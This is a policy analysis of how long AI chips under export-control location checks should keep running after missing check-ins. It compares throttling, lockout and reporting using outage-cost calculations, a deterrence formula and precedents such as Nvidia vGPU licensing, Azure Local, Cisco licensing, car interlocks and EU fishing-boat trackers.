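If the example cluster has four outages a year that average six hours (a quarter of a day), λμ is one day. With no grace period, the cluster loses one day a year, worth $720,000. A six-hour grace period multiplies that loss by e^(−1), or about 0.37, which leaves $265,000. A one-day grace period multiplies it by e^(−4), which leaves $13,200. With a one-week grace period, the expected loss is far less than a cent.

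On these figures, one day looks like plenty. It would also have covered all four service failures described earlier, though the Microsoft 365 outage lasted almost 24 hours.

The calculation overstates the loss for clusters that serve outside users, because a broken connection would leave them idle anyway.

### One long outage can outweigh all the others

The exponential distribution makes very long outages almost impossible. With an average of six hours, the chance that an outage lasts at least 21 days is about 3 in 10^37. But real cables sometimes stay broken for weeks, for example when a repair ship has to wait for a permit or better weather.

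Suppose the site also suffers one 21-day cable cut every ten years. With a seven-day grace period, its chips are locked for the last 14 days, which costs $10.1 million, or about $1.0 million a year over the decade. That is more than the site would lose each year to all its ordinary outages with no grace period. A 30-day grace period would avoid the loss from the cable cut entirely.

The formula still underestimates the loss when the average includes the long cut. Including it raises the site's outages to 4.1 a year and their average length to about 18 hours. With those values and a seven-day grace period, the formula gives an expected loss of about $210 a year, nearly 5,000 times too low. Two sites can have the same average and very different risks, so a regulator choosing a grace period needs a record of the longest outages. The regulator could perhaps get that record from a decade of data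 across many sites, but not from a few years of data at one site.

| Grace period | Yearly loss from ordinary outages | Added yearly loss from one 21-day cut per decade | Computing available to 10,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720,000 | $1.51 million | None |
| One hour | $609,000 | $1.51 million | $30,000 |
| One day | $13,200 | $1.44 million | $720,000 |
| One week | Almost nothing | $1.01 million | $5.0 million |
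| 30 days | Almost nothing | None | $21.6 million |
| 90 days | Almost nothing | None | $64.8 million |

A one-hour grace period barely helps because most of the outages that matter last longer. A week is much better than a day for a site that needs a few days to repair a line, though the averages don't show this because the assumed outages are either short or 21 days long. Extending the period from 30 days to 90 gives away another $43 million and covers very little more. By day 30, an operator has normally had time to arrange another connection or an inspection, and a site without electricity doesn't need a grace period because its chips aren't running.

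### More diversion calls for a shorter grace period

Comparing the last column of the table directly with the others requires knowing how many chips smugglers divert. Suppose they take 50 of every 10,000 chips in a country each year. Between the second day and the twenty-first, each extra day of grace saves an honest cluster about $72,000 a year on average, a tenth of the $720,000 it saves when the long cut happens. The same extra day gives the 50 diverted chips $3,600 worth of computing. Even if the regulator counts a dollar of diverted computing as ten times as bad as a dollar of honest loss, the harm is $36,000, half the saving, so the longer grace period is worthwhile.

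If smugglers take 500 chips a year instead, each extra day does harm valued at $360,000. That is five times the saving, so covering the long cut is no longer worthwhile. Under these assumptions, the best length falls from 21 days to about 14 hours. The drop is sharp because the example has no outages of intermediate length, and real data would give a more gradual one. The factor of ten is a political judgment about how harmful smuggled chips are, so it can't be estimated from outage records.

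The House amendment would let Commerce vary its requirements in this way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting one of their more expensive checks in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An honest data center operator in Malaysia would understandably resent getting less time than operators elsewhere to fix the same kind of broken cable. Varying the grace period by company as well as by country would help, since an operator with several years of good records could earn a longer one.

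As with throttling, time in transit reduces what a smuggler gains if the chip's clock keeps running during shipping. After 21 days of shipping, a seven-day grace period has expired. A 30-day period has nine days left, enough for 10,000 chips to do $6.5 million worth of computing instead of $21.6 million. There is no such reduction when the new user is close enough that the chips spend almost no time in transit.

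### Check in often, but don't trust a single success

The interval between check-ins matters too. A smuggler can check in just before unplugging a chip, which then runs for the whole interval plus the grace period. An honest operator can't choose when a cable breaks, and if it breaks just before a check-in is due, the operator has only the grace period to reconnect.

With weekly check-ins and a one-day grace period, a smuggler who moves a chip just after a check-in has eight days before the grace period ends, while an operator whose connection fails just before a check-in has only one day to fix it. With hourly check-ins and a seven-day grace period, the smuggler has at most seven days and an hour, and the operator always has at least seven days. Frequent check-ins with a long grace period therefore give honest operators more time to fix problems without giving smugglers more time.

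They should also be affordable. The outline suggests that a landmark take about 20 delay measurements in a row and use the fastest. If landmarks checked a million chips this way every hour, they would take about 5,600 measurements a second in total, a modest load for a network of servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for running such a network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that this kind of check was the cheapest option the bill allowed.

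If one successful check-in restarts the full grace period, frequent check-ins give a smuggler more chances to extend it by faking the chip's location. If a faking method worked 5% of the time, a smuggler who tried it once a day would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in a week and a 79% chance in 30 days. With hourly attempts, the smuggler would almost certainly succeed within a week.

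A better rule is to pause the countdown after the first successful check and reset it only after enough checks succeed, such as 18 out of 24 hourly checks. A chip with a slightly unreliable connection would normally pass, and it would keep working during the test. A trick that worked 5% of the time would almost never pass if each attempt were independent. Somebody with a copied key and a computer in the right place could still pass every time.

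Operators also need a limit on repeated lapses. Otherwise a site with a seven-day grace period could go silent for almost a week, reconnect for a day and go silent again, leaving the location of its chips unconfirmed for most of the year. An allowance, such as 30 days in any 12 months, would cap the total. The site in the earlier example would use an average of one day a year on ordinary outages, and even its 21-day cut would fit within the allowance. Once a site had used up its allowance, its next lapse would get a grace period of only one day unless the site had passed an inspection.

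### One missing chip or a silent building?

If only a few chips at a site stop checking in, they should get a shorter grace period than chips at a site that has gone completely silent. A broken cable would cut off every chip in a building, so it can't explain why ten chips are missing while 9,990 others still check in. The ten might be faulty or in transit to a repair shop, but they might also have been stolen.

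This would cost honest operators little. A cluster of 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, as noted earlier. Even if a registration mistake kept every replacement locked for three days, the lost computing would be worth less than $10,000 a year. Locking a broken chip wastes no computing. The operator would still need a warning before a lock interrupted a training run.

The verification service can easily apply different rules to reports. Applying different rules in a lock inside the chip is harder, because a chip that has lost its connection can't detect whether its neighbors have lost theirs. One possible solution is to give a chip the longer grace period only if it can exchange signed messages with, say, 80% of the chips registered at the same site, fast enough to show that they are nearby. This test would deny the longer period to ten stolen chips but grant it to 10,000 chips behind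 a broken cable. It would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole cluster, and a large operator that split its chips between two buildings would have to register each building as a separate site.

The yearly allowance should apply to the whole site for similar reasons. If each chip had its own allowance, an operator could have groups of chips take turns missing check-ins, so that some were always out of sight. A site-wide allowance counted in chip-days would prevent this. An allowance of 30 days for 10,000 chips would be 300,000 chip-days, and each day that any chip missed its check-ins would use one.

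### When should the clock stop?

A failure of the verification service should not use up any of an honest operator's grace period. For reports and yearly allowances, the service can exclude the hours when it was down. A chip that enforces its own lock can't do this without outside help, because it gets no response whether the service has crashed or somebody has unplugged the cable.

The service could publish a signed notice that adds, for example, 48 hours to every chip's grace period. Operators could download it from any website or carry it in on a USB stick, then load it onto their chips. The organization would have to keep the key for these notices on a separate system so it could still sign them during a failure. Smugglers could load the notice too, which would give 10,000 diverted chips up to $1.4 million worth of computing. Excluding chips that had already lapsed when the failure began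 would reduce that amount.

For a long local outage, an inspection could replace the missing check-ins. This might be necessary if the site's backup is a geostationary satellite link, over which it could prove its chips' identities but not their location. A signal takes at least 239 ms to travel one way through the satellite, so the 200 km per millisecond rule would place the chip only within about 48,000 km of the landmark, which is more than the distance around the Earth. The site could still use the link to make a video call for the inspection.

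Avellar and Grunewald describe a video walkthrough in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, which racks to open and what code to hold up. They rate this method as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate fake video in real time, so a walkthrough might justify an extra seven days. An on-site inspection, which they rate more highly, could justify an extra 30 days. Nvidia's own site checks after delivery could also serve as evidence for an extension.

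Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper physical test. BIS would pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, a request for 20 random chips would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could lend the operator replacements in the meantime. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognize a swapped serial number, which would be difficult for a small post.

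Sometimes the regulator will cause the delay. An operator that asks for an inspection on day 3 shouldn't lose its cluster on day 7 because no inspector was free. But a smuggler could make the same request to gain time. A reasonable compromise is to postpone the lock once, by up to a week, which would give a smuggler with 10,000 diverted chips at most another $5 million worth of computing. If an outage lasts several months, Commerce could move the site to periodic on-site audits until it reconnects, since the House amendment already counts such audits as an acceptable mechanism.

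### An escalation ladder

Each response can have its own grace period, based on how much that response would harm an honest operator. An unnecessary alert takes a few minutes to deal with and an unnecessary report leads to some phone calls, so both can come early. Throttling should have a longer grace period, and lockout the longest.

The schedule below has two versions, and all its times count from the lapse. It covers chips that have simply gone silent.

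| | Country with little diversion | Country with more diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the operator | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Report to BIS | 3 days | 1 day |
| Throttling to 70% speed | 7 days | 2 days |
| Lockout | 30 days | 7 days |
| Computing available to 10,000 diverted chips | $16.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Cost of a 21-day outage to an honest cluster, without an extension | $3.0 million | $11.2 million |

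In the first version, a diverted chip runs at full speed for seven days and at 70% for another 23, so it does 23.1 days' worth of work, about a quarter less than with a plain 30-day grace period. A legitimate cluster with a 21-day check-in outage runs at 70% speed for the last two weeks and loses 4.2 days' worth of work.

The stricter version removes most of the smuggler's gain but almost quadruples an honest operator's losses from a long outage. Extensions therefore matter most in countries where regulators trust operators least. If BIS arranged a video walkthrough by day 2 and visited the site by day 9, two days after the lockout would otherwise have started, a seven-day extension from the walkthrough would keep the cluster at full speed until the visit. A 30-day extension from the visit would then cover the rest of the outage. A regulator without enough inspectors to meet those deadlines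 should not adopt the stricter schedule.

Stronger evidence of a violation should shorten the grace period. If a chip replies quickly to a landmark in a prohibited country, its connection is working, so the operator needs no grace period to repair it. Signs of tampering justify an immediate report, though the operator should have a chance to explain them before a lockout. If a chip replies slowly but still signs correctly, the operator should get at least as much time as if the chip had not replied, because a telecom company may have to restore a faster route first.

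## What happened when other equipment missed its check-ins?

The times in the escalation ladder are illustrative, but makers and regulators of other equipment have had to choose real ones. Nvidia slows down virtual GPUs that can't get a software licence. Microsoft restricts servers that lose contact with its cloud, and Cisco used to require regular contact from its network equipment. Arizona locks cars whose breath testers report a fault, and the European Union has kept fishing boats in port when their satellite trackers failed. Most users of these systems have a known address and something to lose, while a chip smuggler may have neither. The five cases are therefore better evidence of what honest operators will tolerate than of what deters evaders.

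### Nvidia already slows down some data-center GPUs

Nvidia's vGPU software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines (VMs), which are simulated computers sharing one server. Each VM borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The licences are meant to make customers pay for the software, so the licence server doesn't check where the GPU is. Unlike Fleet Intelligence, which can't change how a GPU runs, vGPU responds when a licence lapses.

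Nvidia's *Licensing* describes the version for AI and other computing. A VM that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to "an idle level". A licensed VM that loses contact with the licence server gets a grace period of seven days by default if it uses Nvidia's cloud service, and customers with their own licence server can set a different period. Full capability returns as soon as the VM gets a licence.

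The versions of Nvidia's virtual GPU software for graphics work slow down in two steps, according to the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. After 20 minutes without a licence, the software limits the display to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working, so the throttle becomes a lockout for AI work. The newer release 20 keeps both time limits.

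A regulator could copy the distinction between 20 minutes and seven days. A VM that held a licence yesterday probably belongs to a paying customer, whereas one that has never held a licence has no record. A chip with months of good check-ins could likewise get a week, and a new chip 20 minutes. The shorter period would suit chips that smugglers ship on before anyone installs them. At $3 an hour per chip, 20 minutes of computing is worth $1 per chip, or $10,000 for 10,000 chips.

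The graphics versions count time from when the VM starts, so an owner who restarts it every 20 minutes apparently gets another 20 minutes each time. If each restart took five minutes, the VM would still run at full capability 80% of the time. To avoid this weakness, a chip's grace period has to keep running through restarts.

Smugglers can also avoid vGPU by running the GPU undivided. For some such uses, such as ordinary PC programs, Nvidia relies on the licence contract alone, which works reasonably well against a university with a legal department but not against a shell company.

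Under vGPU licensing, some of Nvidia's data-center customers already accept that their GPUs will nearly stop after a week without contact. That makes it harder to argue that no serious customer would accept such a rule. The licensing doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement that its GPUs have no kill switches, because the restriction is in software the customer chose to install.

### A licence server wiped by mistake

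A mistake at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) shows how an honest customer can lapse. On Friday, March 15, 2024, an engineer reinstalled the university's virtual GPU licence server, believing that nobody used it. Staff noticed the following Tuesday afternoon, when new GPU virtual machines couldn't get licences. According to NTNU (2024), they had the server working again in under two hours, but every running virtual machine then needed a new configuration file before it could renew its licence.

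The fault took four days to find and less than two hours to fix at the server. An automatic alert in the first hour would have helped more than a longer grace period. The repaired server's log shows a 24-hour licence. A VM with a licence that short would have lost it over the weekend, before anyone knew about the problem.

NTNU also warned that running VMs would lose their licences if they restarted. Under Nvidia's rules, a restart during a failure can therefore cut the time an operator has left from several days to 20 minutes. Engineers often restart malfunctioning machines, so an alert about a lapse should include a warning not to restart.

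A wrong clock can also cause a false lapse. The licence server refuses a request if its clock and the VM's differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them failed to adjust for daylight saving time. The refusal is meant to stop customers from prolonging a licence by turning back a clock, and Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) lists the issue's status as "Not a bug". If a location rule relied on a clock in the chip, a strict clock check would likewise make cheating harder but also fail honest operators whose clocks drift.

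Long licences caused a different problem. Nvidia (2025) warned that a VM that doesn't shut down cleanly keeps its licence for seven days, so a test laboratory that creates and discards many VMs can run out of licences. Nvidia's remedy is to shorten them. Petrie's chip licences wouldn't have this problem, because each works on only one chip and no one else needs it.

Customers who don't want to depend on Nvidia's cloud can run up to nine licence servers of their own that take over from each other, according to Nvidia's licensing guide, or install a licence file on a machine with no network connection. The files that supply a customer's own licence server are valid for three years.

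A three-year licence file is tolerable when the only loss is a software fee, but it would be far too long for a location rule, because three years of computing at $3 an hour is worth about $79,000 per chip. The licence server is also software, so a smuggler could copy it and take it with the chips. A location rule could use the same arrangement only if the files expired much sooner.

Nvidia does all the maintenance on the cloud service, and according to its FAQ, customers can't restart the service themselves. Nvidia (2025) reported no downtime in the 90 days to April 19, 2025, but that period is too short to show how often a failure as rare as the 15-hour AWS disruption might happen.

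### Azure Local blocks new work and leaves the old alone

Azure Local is Microsoft software that runs virtual machines (VMs) on servers in a customer's own building while the customer manages them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to the *Azure Local FAQ*, the servers must synchronize with Azure at least once every 30 days. If they don't, the management portal marks them "Out of policy" and the customer can't create new VMs until the servers synchronize again. Existing VMs continue to run normally, and the FAQ gives no time limit for this.

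The same platform has another 30-day limit, with much harsher consequences. Some customers use the platform to run Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, and Microsoft gives those Kubernetes clusters certificates that last 30 days. If a cluster stays disconnected for longer, it may stop working, and the customer may have to delete and rebuild it. Microsoft's licensing rule lets running work continue, but an expired certificate can still stop it. A chip rule that promised to let running work continue would need to cover every certificate that work depends on.

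Reconnecting equipment may not be enough to restore its good standing. In a February 2026 thread on a Microsoft support forum (Microsoft, 2026), an operator whose cluster had fallen out of policy was working with Microsoft's support staff to fix the problem. One thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a verification service would still need enough support staff to help many sites at once after a regional cable cut.

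Customers disliked the connection requirement even though it spares running work. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) called it one of the biggest obstacles to adoption and noted that billing was one reason for the requirement. Microsoft has since developed a version of Azure Local that can run permanently disconnected. To get it, customers must justify their business need to Microsoft and accept a limited range of services, according to *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026). Microsoft declared it generally available in early 2026, but a Computer Weekly opinion piece, *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't*, disputes that it was ready.

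Microsoft's disconnected version is some of the better evidence on how foreign governments might react to chips that have to check in. Microsoft markets it to customers who want control over their own computing, so demand doesn't come only from places with poor internet connections. But Microsoft could exempt these customers because it gave up little more than convenience and a simple way to bill. BIS would find it much harder to exempt a chip from location checks, and would presumably ask for inspections in return.

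### Could a lapsed chip finish its work but refuse to start more?

Microsoft's approach suggests a response that is missing from the escalation ladder. A lapsed chip could continue its current work but start no new work until it completes a check-in. Its effectiveness would depend on what counts as new work.

Large training runs restart often. At the rate of unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted 4.7 times a day. If the chips treated each restart as new work, a lapse would probably stop the whole run on the first day.

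It would be better to let a chip whose authorization has lapsed keep accepting jobs until it is switched off, and to require a new authorization when it next starts up. A chip that a smuggler switched off for shipping would then arrive locked, as it would under Bill Foster's proposed startup check. An honest operator with a broken cable would leave the servers running and lose very little.

If every interruption forced the operator to switch off an eight-chip server that then couldn't start again, the example cluster would still lose about 100 of its 1,250 servers in a 21-day outage. This assumption is pessimistic, because restarting the software is often enough. Most of the servers would drop out well after the first day, so the total loss would be about 8,400 chip-days, worth $600,000. A lockout after seven days would cost the same operator $10.1 million.

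The main risk is a power failure during the network outage. A flood or storm can cause both, and the whole site then couldn't restart. Operators would need the emergency codes described earlier, or a nearby landmark that can still reach the site.

Some smugglers could get around the rule by keeping a server switched on while they move it. Suppose each idle chip and its share of the server draw 300 watts, the fixed power use in the throttling example. Keeping eight chips on for a 24-hour trip would then take about 58 kWh, roughly the capacity of an electric car's battery. This is feasible for one server but would be very awkward for 1,250. An attacker who could power only the part of the chip that stores its authorization would need far less energy.

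Like any check at startup, the rule also doesn't stop chips that stay where they are and keep running. A final deadline after which even running chips must stop would limit this gap but would bring back some of the outage risk.

### Why Cisco stopped requiring monthly contact

Cisco, which makes network switches and routers, loosened its check-in rules instead of locking devices out. Under its older Smart Licensing system, a device started in evaluation mode, the customer had to register it, and it then had to contact Cisco's cloud every 30 days. Cisco dropped all three requirements with versions 17.3.2 and 17.4.1 of its operating system. Customers now have to report which licences they use.

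The reporting works much like the reporting-only response for chips. According to Cisco's *Introduction to Smart Licensing*, each device produces a signed, timestamped record of its licence use, which customers can send directly or by other routes. Cisco also replaced the various licence states with a single one, "In-use". Customers can change the licences they use without the device enforcing anything, as long as they report the change, according to Cisco's *Smart Licensing Using Policy FAQ* (2024).

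Cisco's stated reasons are mostly about convenience. *Classic Smart Licensing vs Smart Licensing Using Policy* emphasizes that a device now works straight out of the box. Another Cisco post, also called *Introduction to Smart Licensing*, adds that the new scheme complies with customers' security policies. Citing "intense customer interest," Cisco also developed a small program that can carry the reports as files for customers who didn't want their devices connected to the internet at all.

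These are Cisco's sales arguments, and it gives no figures on how many devices lapsed by mistake under the old system or how many customers underpay under the new one. The change does show that a large equipment maker with a strong incentive to collect its fees decided that the benefits of regular contact didn't justify annoying customers. But Cisco can recover lost fees later by billing a customer that used too many licences, whereas BIS can't reverse a military training run that a laboratory in China has already completed.

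Cisco also kept a stricter rule for some software. According to Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy*, a licence's "enforcement type" determines whether it needs authorization before use, and the small program for offline customers can also handle authorization codes for trade-controlled software. So Cisco relaxed its checks where only its own revenue was at stake, but could still require permission where trade controls applied. That exception is closer to the problem of AI chips than the general rule is, though it supports a check before a chip first runs more strongly than one that repeats every week.

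### Breath testers and fishing boats

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car, which won't start if the driver has been drinking. Arizona Department of Transportation's *Need further clarification on what puts a device into lockout?* explains that any tampering, circumvention or malfunction the device detects triggers an "early recall", followed by a lockout 72 hours later.

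Arizona gives a suspected tamperer the same three days as a driver with a faulty device. This is more lenient than necessary when the evidence of tampering is clear, but nobody has to decide who is at fault before the countdown starts. If the driver brings the car in to clear the recall, a technician can repair the device and look for signs of tampering in the same visit. For AI chips, reconnection and inspection are usually separate, so one faked check-in could clear a diverted chip's lapse without anybody inspecting the chip.

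Three days is a reasonable time to drive to a service center, but it would often be too short for BIS to send an inspector to a data center in Malaysia. The 72-hour period is therefore a useful model only where someone can do the inspection locally.

An interlock also controls only the car it is fitted to, so the driver can borrow another. Buyers of smuggled chips could similarly turn to unlocked ones for some years, because many H100s without a lock are already in use. Locking new chips would raise the price of the older ones, and smugglers would probably turn to those first.

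The fishing-boat rules are the closest in purpose to chip tracking, because both are meant to establish where something is. Larger fishing boats in the EU carry a satellite tracker that regularly sends their position to the authorities. Under the detailed rules the EU adopted in 2011, if the tracker failed at sea, the captain had to report the boat's position every four hours by other means. Once in port, the boat could not leave until the tracker worked or the authorities gave permission. The EU overhauled its fisheries-control law in 2023, so the current requirements may differ.

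The captain's reports depend on the captain's honesty, and a crew that is fishing illegally can call in a false position. Crews may also go silent for other reasons, such as hiding a good fishing ground from competitors. Similarly, a data center operator may keep a site off the internet for security, and an investigator can't dismiss that explanation just because a smuggler might give it too.

Officials can enforce the rule because a boat has to return to port to land its catch, and they can wait for it there. A smuggled accelerator never has to return. The nearest equivalent is when its owner wants a repair, a firmware update or permission to buy more chips, and a buyer who wants none of those can stay away for the life of the hardware.

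### Who can restart the equipment?

| System | Time before the response | Work under way | New work | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia vGPU for computing | 20 minutes with no first licence; 7 days by default after losing contact | Slows to an idle level | Slows to an idle level | Customer's own licence server, or a licence file |
| Azure Local | 30 days | VMs continue | No new VMs | Special version, if Microsoft agrees |
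| Cisco's current scheme | No lockout for ordinary licences | Continues | Continues | Reports sent as files |
| Arizona interlock | 72 hours after a recall begins | A running engine keeps going | Car won't start | Service visit |
| EU fishing boats, 2011 rules | Manual reports begin at once | Trip continues | Boat stays in port | Position reports every four hours |

Azure Local, the interlock and the fishing rules all let the current activity finish and block the next one. This is partly because stopping a car engine on a highway or ordering a boat to drift would be dangerous, and shutting down a hospital's VMs over a missed connection would be hard to defend. Nvidia's vGPU software is the exception, although it gives a machine in good standing a week before slowing it. A chip that keeps running until somebody switches it off would follow the more common pattern.

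All of these systems except the interlock also let users comply without a live connection. But most of the fallbacks depend on trusting the user or being able to punish them. Cisco accepts a file of usage records from customers under contract, and a European authority can fine a captain. A file from an unknown reseller in a third country deserves less trust, even if a chip signed it, because a signature doesn't prove where the chip is. The kind of inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe would be a safer fallback for the resale route. A signed file could be enough for a cloud company with hundreds of millions of dollars in the US market.

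Whoever would bear the loss from cheating usually controls the override. Microsoft decides which customers can disconnect permanently, and fisheries authorities decide whether a boat may sail with a broken tracker. Nvidia lets customers run their own licence servers, but the loss it risks is unpaid fees. By the same logic, BIS would want to approve extensions itself instead of leaving them to the data center or the chipmaker. An honest operator that needed an extension on a weekend would then depend on how quickly BIS responded.

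Nvidia and Microsoft also had a commercial reason to give customers plenty of time, because a vendor that stops honest customers' work loses their business. BIS would lose no sales if it locked a compliant data center by mistake, which is another reason to make it pay for false lockouts.

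## Which lapse response deters most for the outage risk it adds?

A lapse response can deter an evader by making a diverted chip less useful or by raising the chance that somebody gets caught. One formula can cover both effects, so the responses can be compared on the same assumptions.

### How much of its value does a diverted chip keep?

Suppose an evader wants *L* days of use from a chip. The chip lapses when the evader diverts it, then runs normally for a grace period of *G* days. After that it keeps a share *s* of its performance, which is 0 under a lockout and 1 under reporting only. There is also a chance *c* that the evader defeats the lock or throttle, in which case the chip carries on at full speed. On average, the chip keeps this share of its value:

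R = [G + (L − G)(c + (1 − c)s)] / L.

The evader's expected gain is *RV* − *pF*, where *V* is the value of all *L* days of use, *R* is the share of that value the evader keeps, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. Lockouts and throttling reduce *R*, while reports raise *p*.

Rearranging the formula gives the share of the value that the evader loses:

1 − R = (1 − G/L) × (1 − c) × (1 − s).

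The three factors are the share of the time left after the grace period, the chance that the lock holds, and the share of performance it removes. If any of them is close to zero, the other two hardly matter.

In the examples below, the evader wants 1,000 days of use and has a 10% chance of defeating the lock, except where the table gives other figures.

| Response | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
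| Reporting only | 1.00 |
| Throttling to 30% speed after 30 days | 0.39 |
| Lockout after 90 days | 0.18 |
| Lockout after 30 days | 0.13 |
| Lockout after 1 day | 0.10 |
| Lockout after 30 days, 90% chance of defeating the lock | 0.90 |
| Lockout after 30 days, evader needs only 90 days of use | 0.40 |

Extending the grace period from one day to 90 lets the evader keep only eight more percentage points of the value. But if the lock fails nine times in ten, the evader keeps 90%, nearly as much as under reporting alone. Raising c, the chance that the lock works, by ten percentage points offsets 108 extra days of grace for an evader who wants 1,000 days, and about a week for one who wants 90. The strength of the lock therefore matters more than the grace period, except when the evader needs the chips for only a few months.

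At the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips provide $720 million of computing in 1,000 days. A lockout after 30 days would leave the evader about $91 million of that. Only $21.6 million would come from the grace period, and the rest from locks that fail.

The 10% failure rate is a guess at an average, and actual results could be very uneven. A flaw in shared firmware might let one attacker unlock every chip, so an evader could end up able to use nearly all of its chips or almost none.

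The formula also assumes that an evader who can defeat the lock does so immediately. If the evader has a 90% chance of success but needs a year from the lapse, the share of value kept falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The remaining days are probably also worth less because newer chips will be available.

A chip that successfully fakes its check-ins never lapses, so it triggers neither a lockout nor a report. If a fifth of diverted chips did this, a lockout after 30 days would leave 0.30 of the value on average instead of 0.13.

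### A small reseller

IAPS classifies attackers by how much they would spend on an attack and how much they fear discovery. Basic security is probably enough for US technology companies because they have so much to lose. A small reseller has little money for attacks but may not fear discovery much, since it can close one shell company and open another.

RV matters most for this evader. The reseller in the earlier example buys servers for $1 million and sells them in China for $1.5 million, so the deal loses money if R falls below two-thirds. Buyers who understood the lapse response would pay only about $190,000 with a 30-day lockout, or about $583,000 with throttling to 30% after 30 days. Either response would make the deal unprofitable even without a fine.

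The lock doesn't have to be very good to make resale unprofitable. With a 30-day grace period, the reseller breaks even only if buyers expect about a two-in-three chance of defeating the lock. If they expect a one-in-ten chance, the reseller needs a grace period of 630 days to break even.

But the lock deters buyers only if they know about it. A server that reaches China within the grace period works normally, so a reseller could demonstrate it, take the money and disappear before it locks. This trick should stop working once enough buyers have lost money, and BIS could speed that up by publicizing the lock.

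### A company that diverts a whole cluster

A company that moves 10,000 chips out of an approved data center probably wants the computing power for itself or for a large customer. If it can't buy such chips legally, it may value them well above the market price, so reducing R might not deter it. But it may also have bank accounts, managers and future orders within reach of US authorities, so pF usually matters most for this evader.

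Suppose the penalty, including lost future business, is twice the value of the computing. Under reporting only, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50% to eliminate the expected gain. Throttling to 30% after 30 days would lower that threshold to 19%, and a lockout after 30 days would lower it to 6%. The calculation ignores what the company paid for the chips, so the real thresholds are lower. Reporting still works well in combination with throttling or lockout, because investigators don't need to catch nearly as many evaders when each has less to gain.

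Large diversions are also harder to hide. *The Chip Security Act*, a 2025 blog post supporting the bill, argues that location checks deter large projects most because such projects would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The post also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate Senate bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected, or $10 million to $30 million on a $100 million fine. Moving a cluster takes drivers, technicians and accountants, any of whom might report the diversion for a reward that large.

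The grace period matters more if the company needs the cluster for one training run. Meta's Llama 3 failure data covered 54 days. If the company needed 54 days of computing, a lockout after 30 days would leave it 60% of the value, compared with 22% after a seven-day grace period. An unfinished model may be worth much less than 60% of a finished one, but the company could copy its last checkpoint to other chips and continue training.

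### A state-backed buyer

Penalties have little effect on a foreign military laboratory. IAPS calls such attackers "openly adversarial", meaning they will spend heavily and don't mind if someone discovers the attack. The laboratory's gain depends mostly on c, which it can raise by hiring engineers and buying equipment.

If the engineers find a firmware flaw, they can use it on every chip with the same firmware version, so the cost per chip falls as they smuggle more, but a physical attack must be repeated on each chip and doesn't get cheaper this way. Petrie's embedded lock is meant to protect 10,000 chips against a covert project with about $1 billion to spend, or $100,000 a chip. At a rental price of $3 an hour, 1,000 days of computing on one chip is worth $72,000. A lock that met Petrie's goal would therefore cost more to defeat than the computing is worth, unless the laboratory valued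 the computing well above the rental price.

Without such a lock, a state-backed buyer could keep nearly all of the value under any of the responses. Reports would still be useful because the laboratory needs a supplier, and pF matters again for the supplier, who may fear prison or losing access to chips.

### Deterrence and outage risk side by side

The table below assumes the same evader as before, who has a 10% chance of defeating the lock. The honest cluster has 10,000 chips, four short outages a year and one 21-day cable cut per decade. The staged response is the earlier schedule for a country with little diversion: an alert, a report, throttling to 70% after seven days and a lockout after 30. C marks a calculation from assumed inputs, E evidence from existing equipment and J a judgment.

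| | Reporting only | Throttling to 30% after 30 days | Immediate lockout | Lockout after 30 days | Staged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value kept, evader needs 1,000 days | 1.00 (C) | 0.39 (C) | 0.10 (C) | 0.13 (C) | 0.12 (C) |
| Value kept, evader needs 90 days | 1.00 (C) | 0.58 (C) | 0.10 (C) | 0.40 (C) | 0.33 (C) |
| Chance of getting caught | Higher if somebody follows up (J) | Little change (J) | Little change (J) | Little change (J) | Higher if somebody follows up (J) |
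| Yearly outage loss for the honest cluster | None (C) | Almost none (C) | $2.2 million (C) | Almost none (C) | $300,000 (C) |
| If the verification service never returns | Chips keep running (J) | Chips stay at 30% speed (J) | Chips stop at once (J) | Chips stop after 30 days (J) | Chips stop after 30 days (J) |
| Nearest precedent | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence (E) | Nvidia's vGPU for computing (E) | Secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware (E) | Arizona's interlocks, after 72 hours (E) | Nvidia's vGPU for graphics, which slows AI work and then stops it (E) |

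Immediate lockout is a poor choice against an evader who wants the chips for years. It removes only three more percentage points of the chips' value to the evader than a lockout after 30 days, but costs each honest cluster $2.2 million a year. Throttling after 30 days causes about the same loss from ordinary outages as a lockout after 30 days, but leaves the evader with three times as much value. The main advantage of throttling is that chips would still run, slowly, if the verification service never came back.

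That last risk is unlikely to occur, but the loss would be large. If somebody destroyed the licensing keys and an honest cluster with 1,000 days of work ahead of it locked permanently after 30 days, the operator would lose $698 million worth of computing. At a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the average loss would be $698,000 a year, more than twice the staged response's loss from cable cuts.

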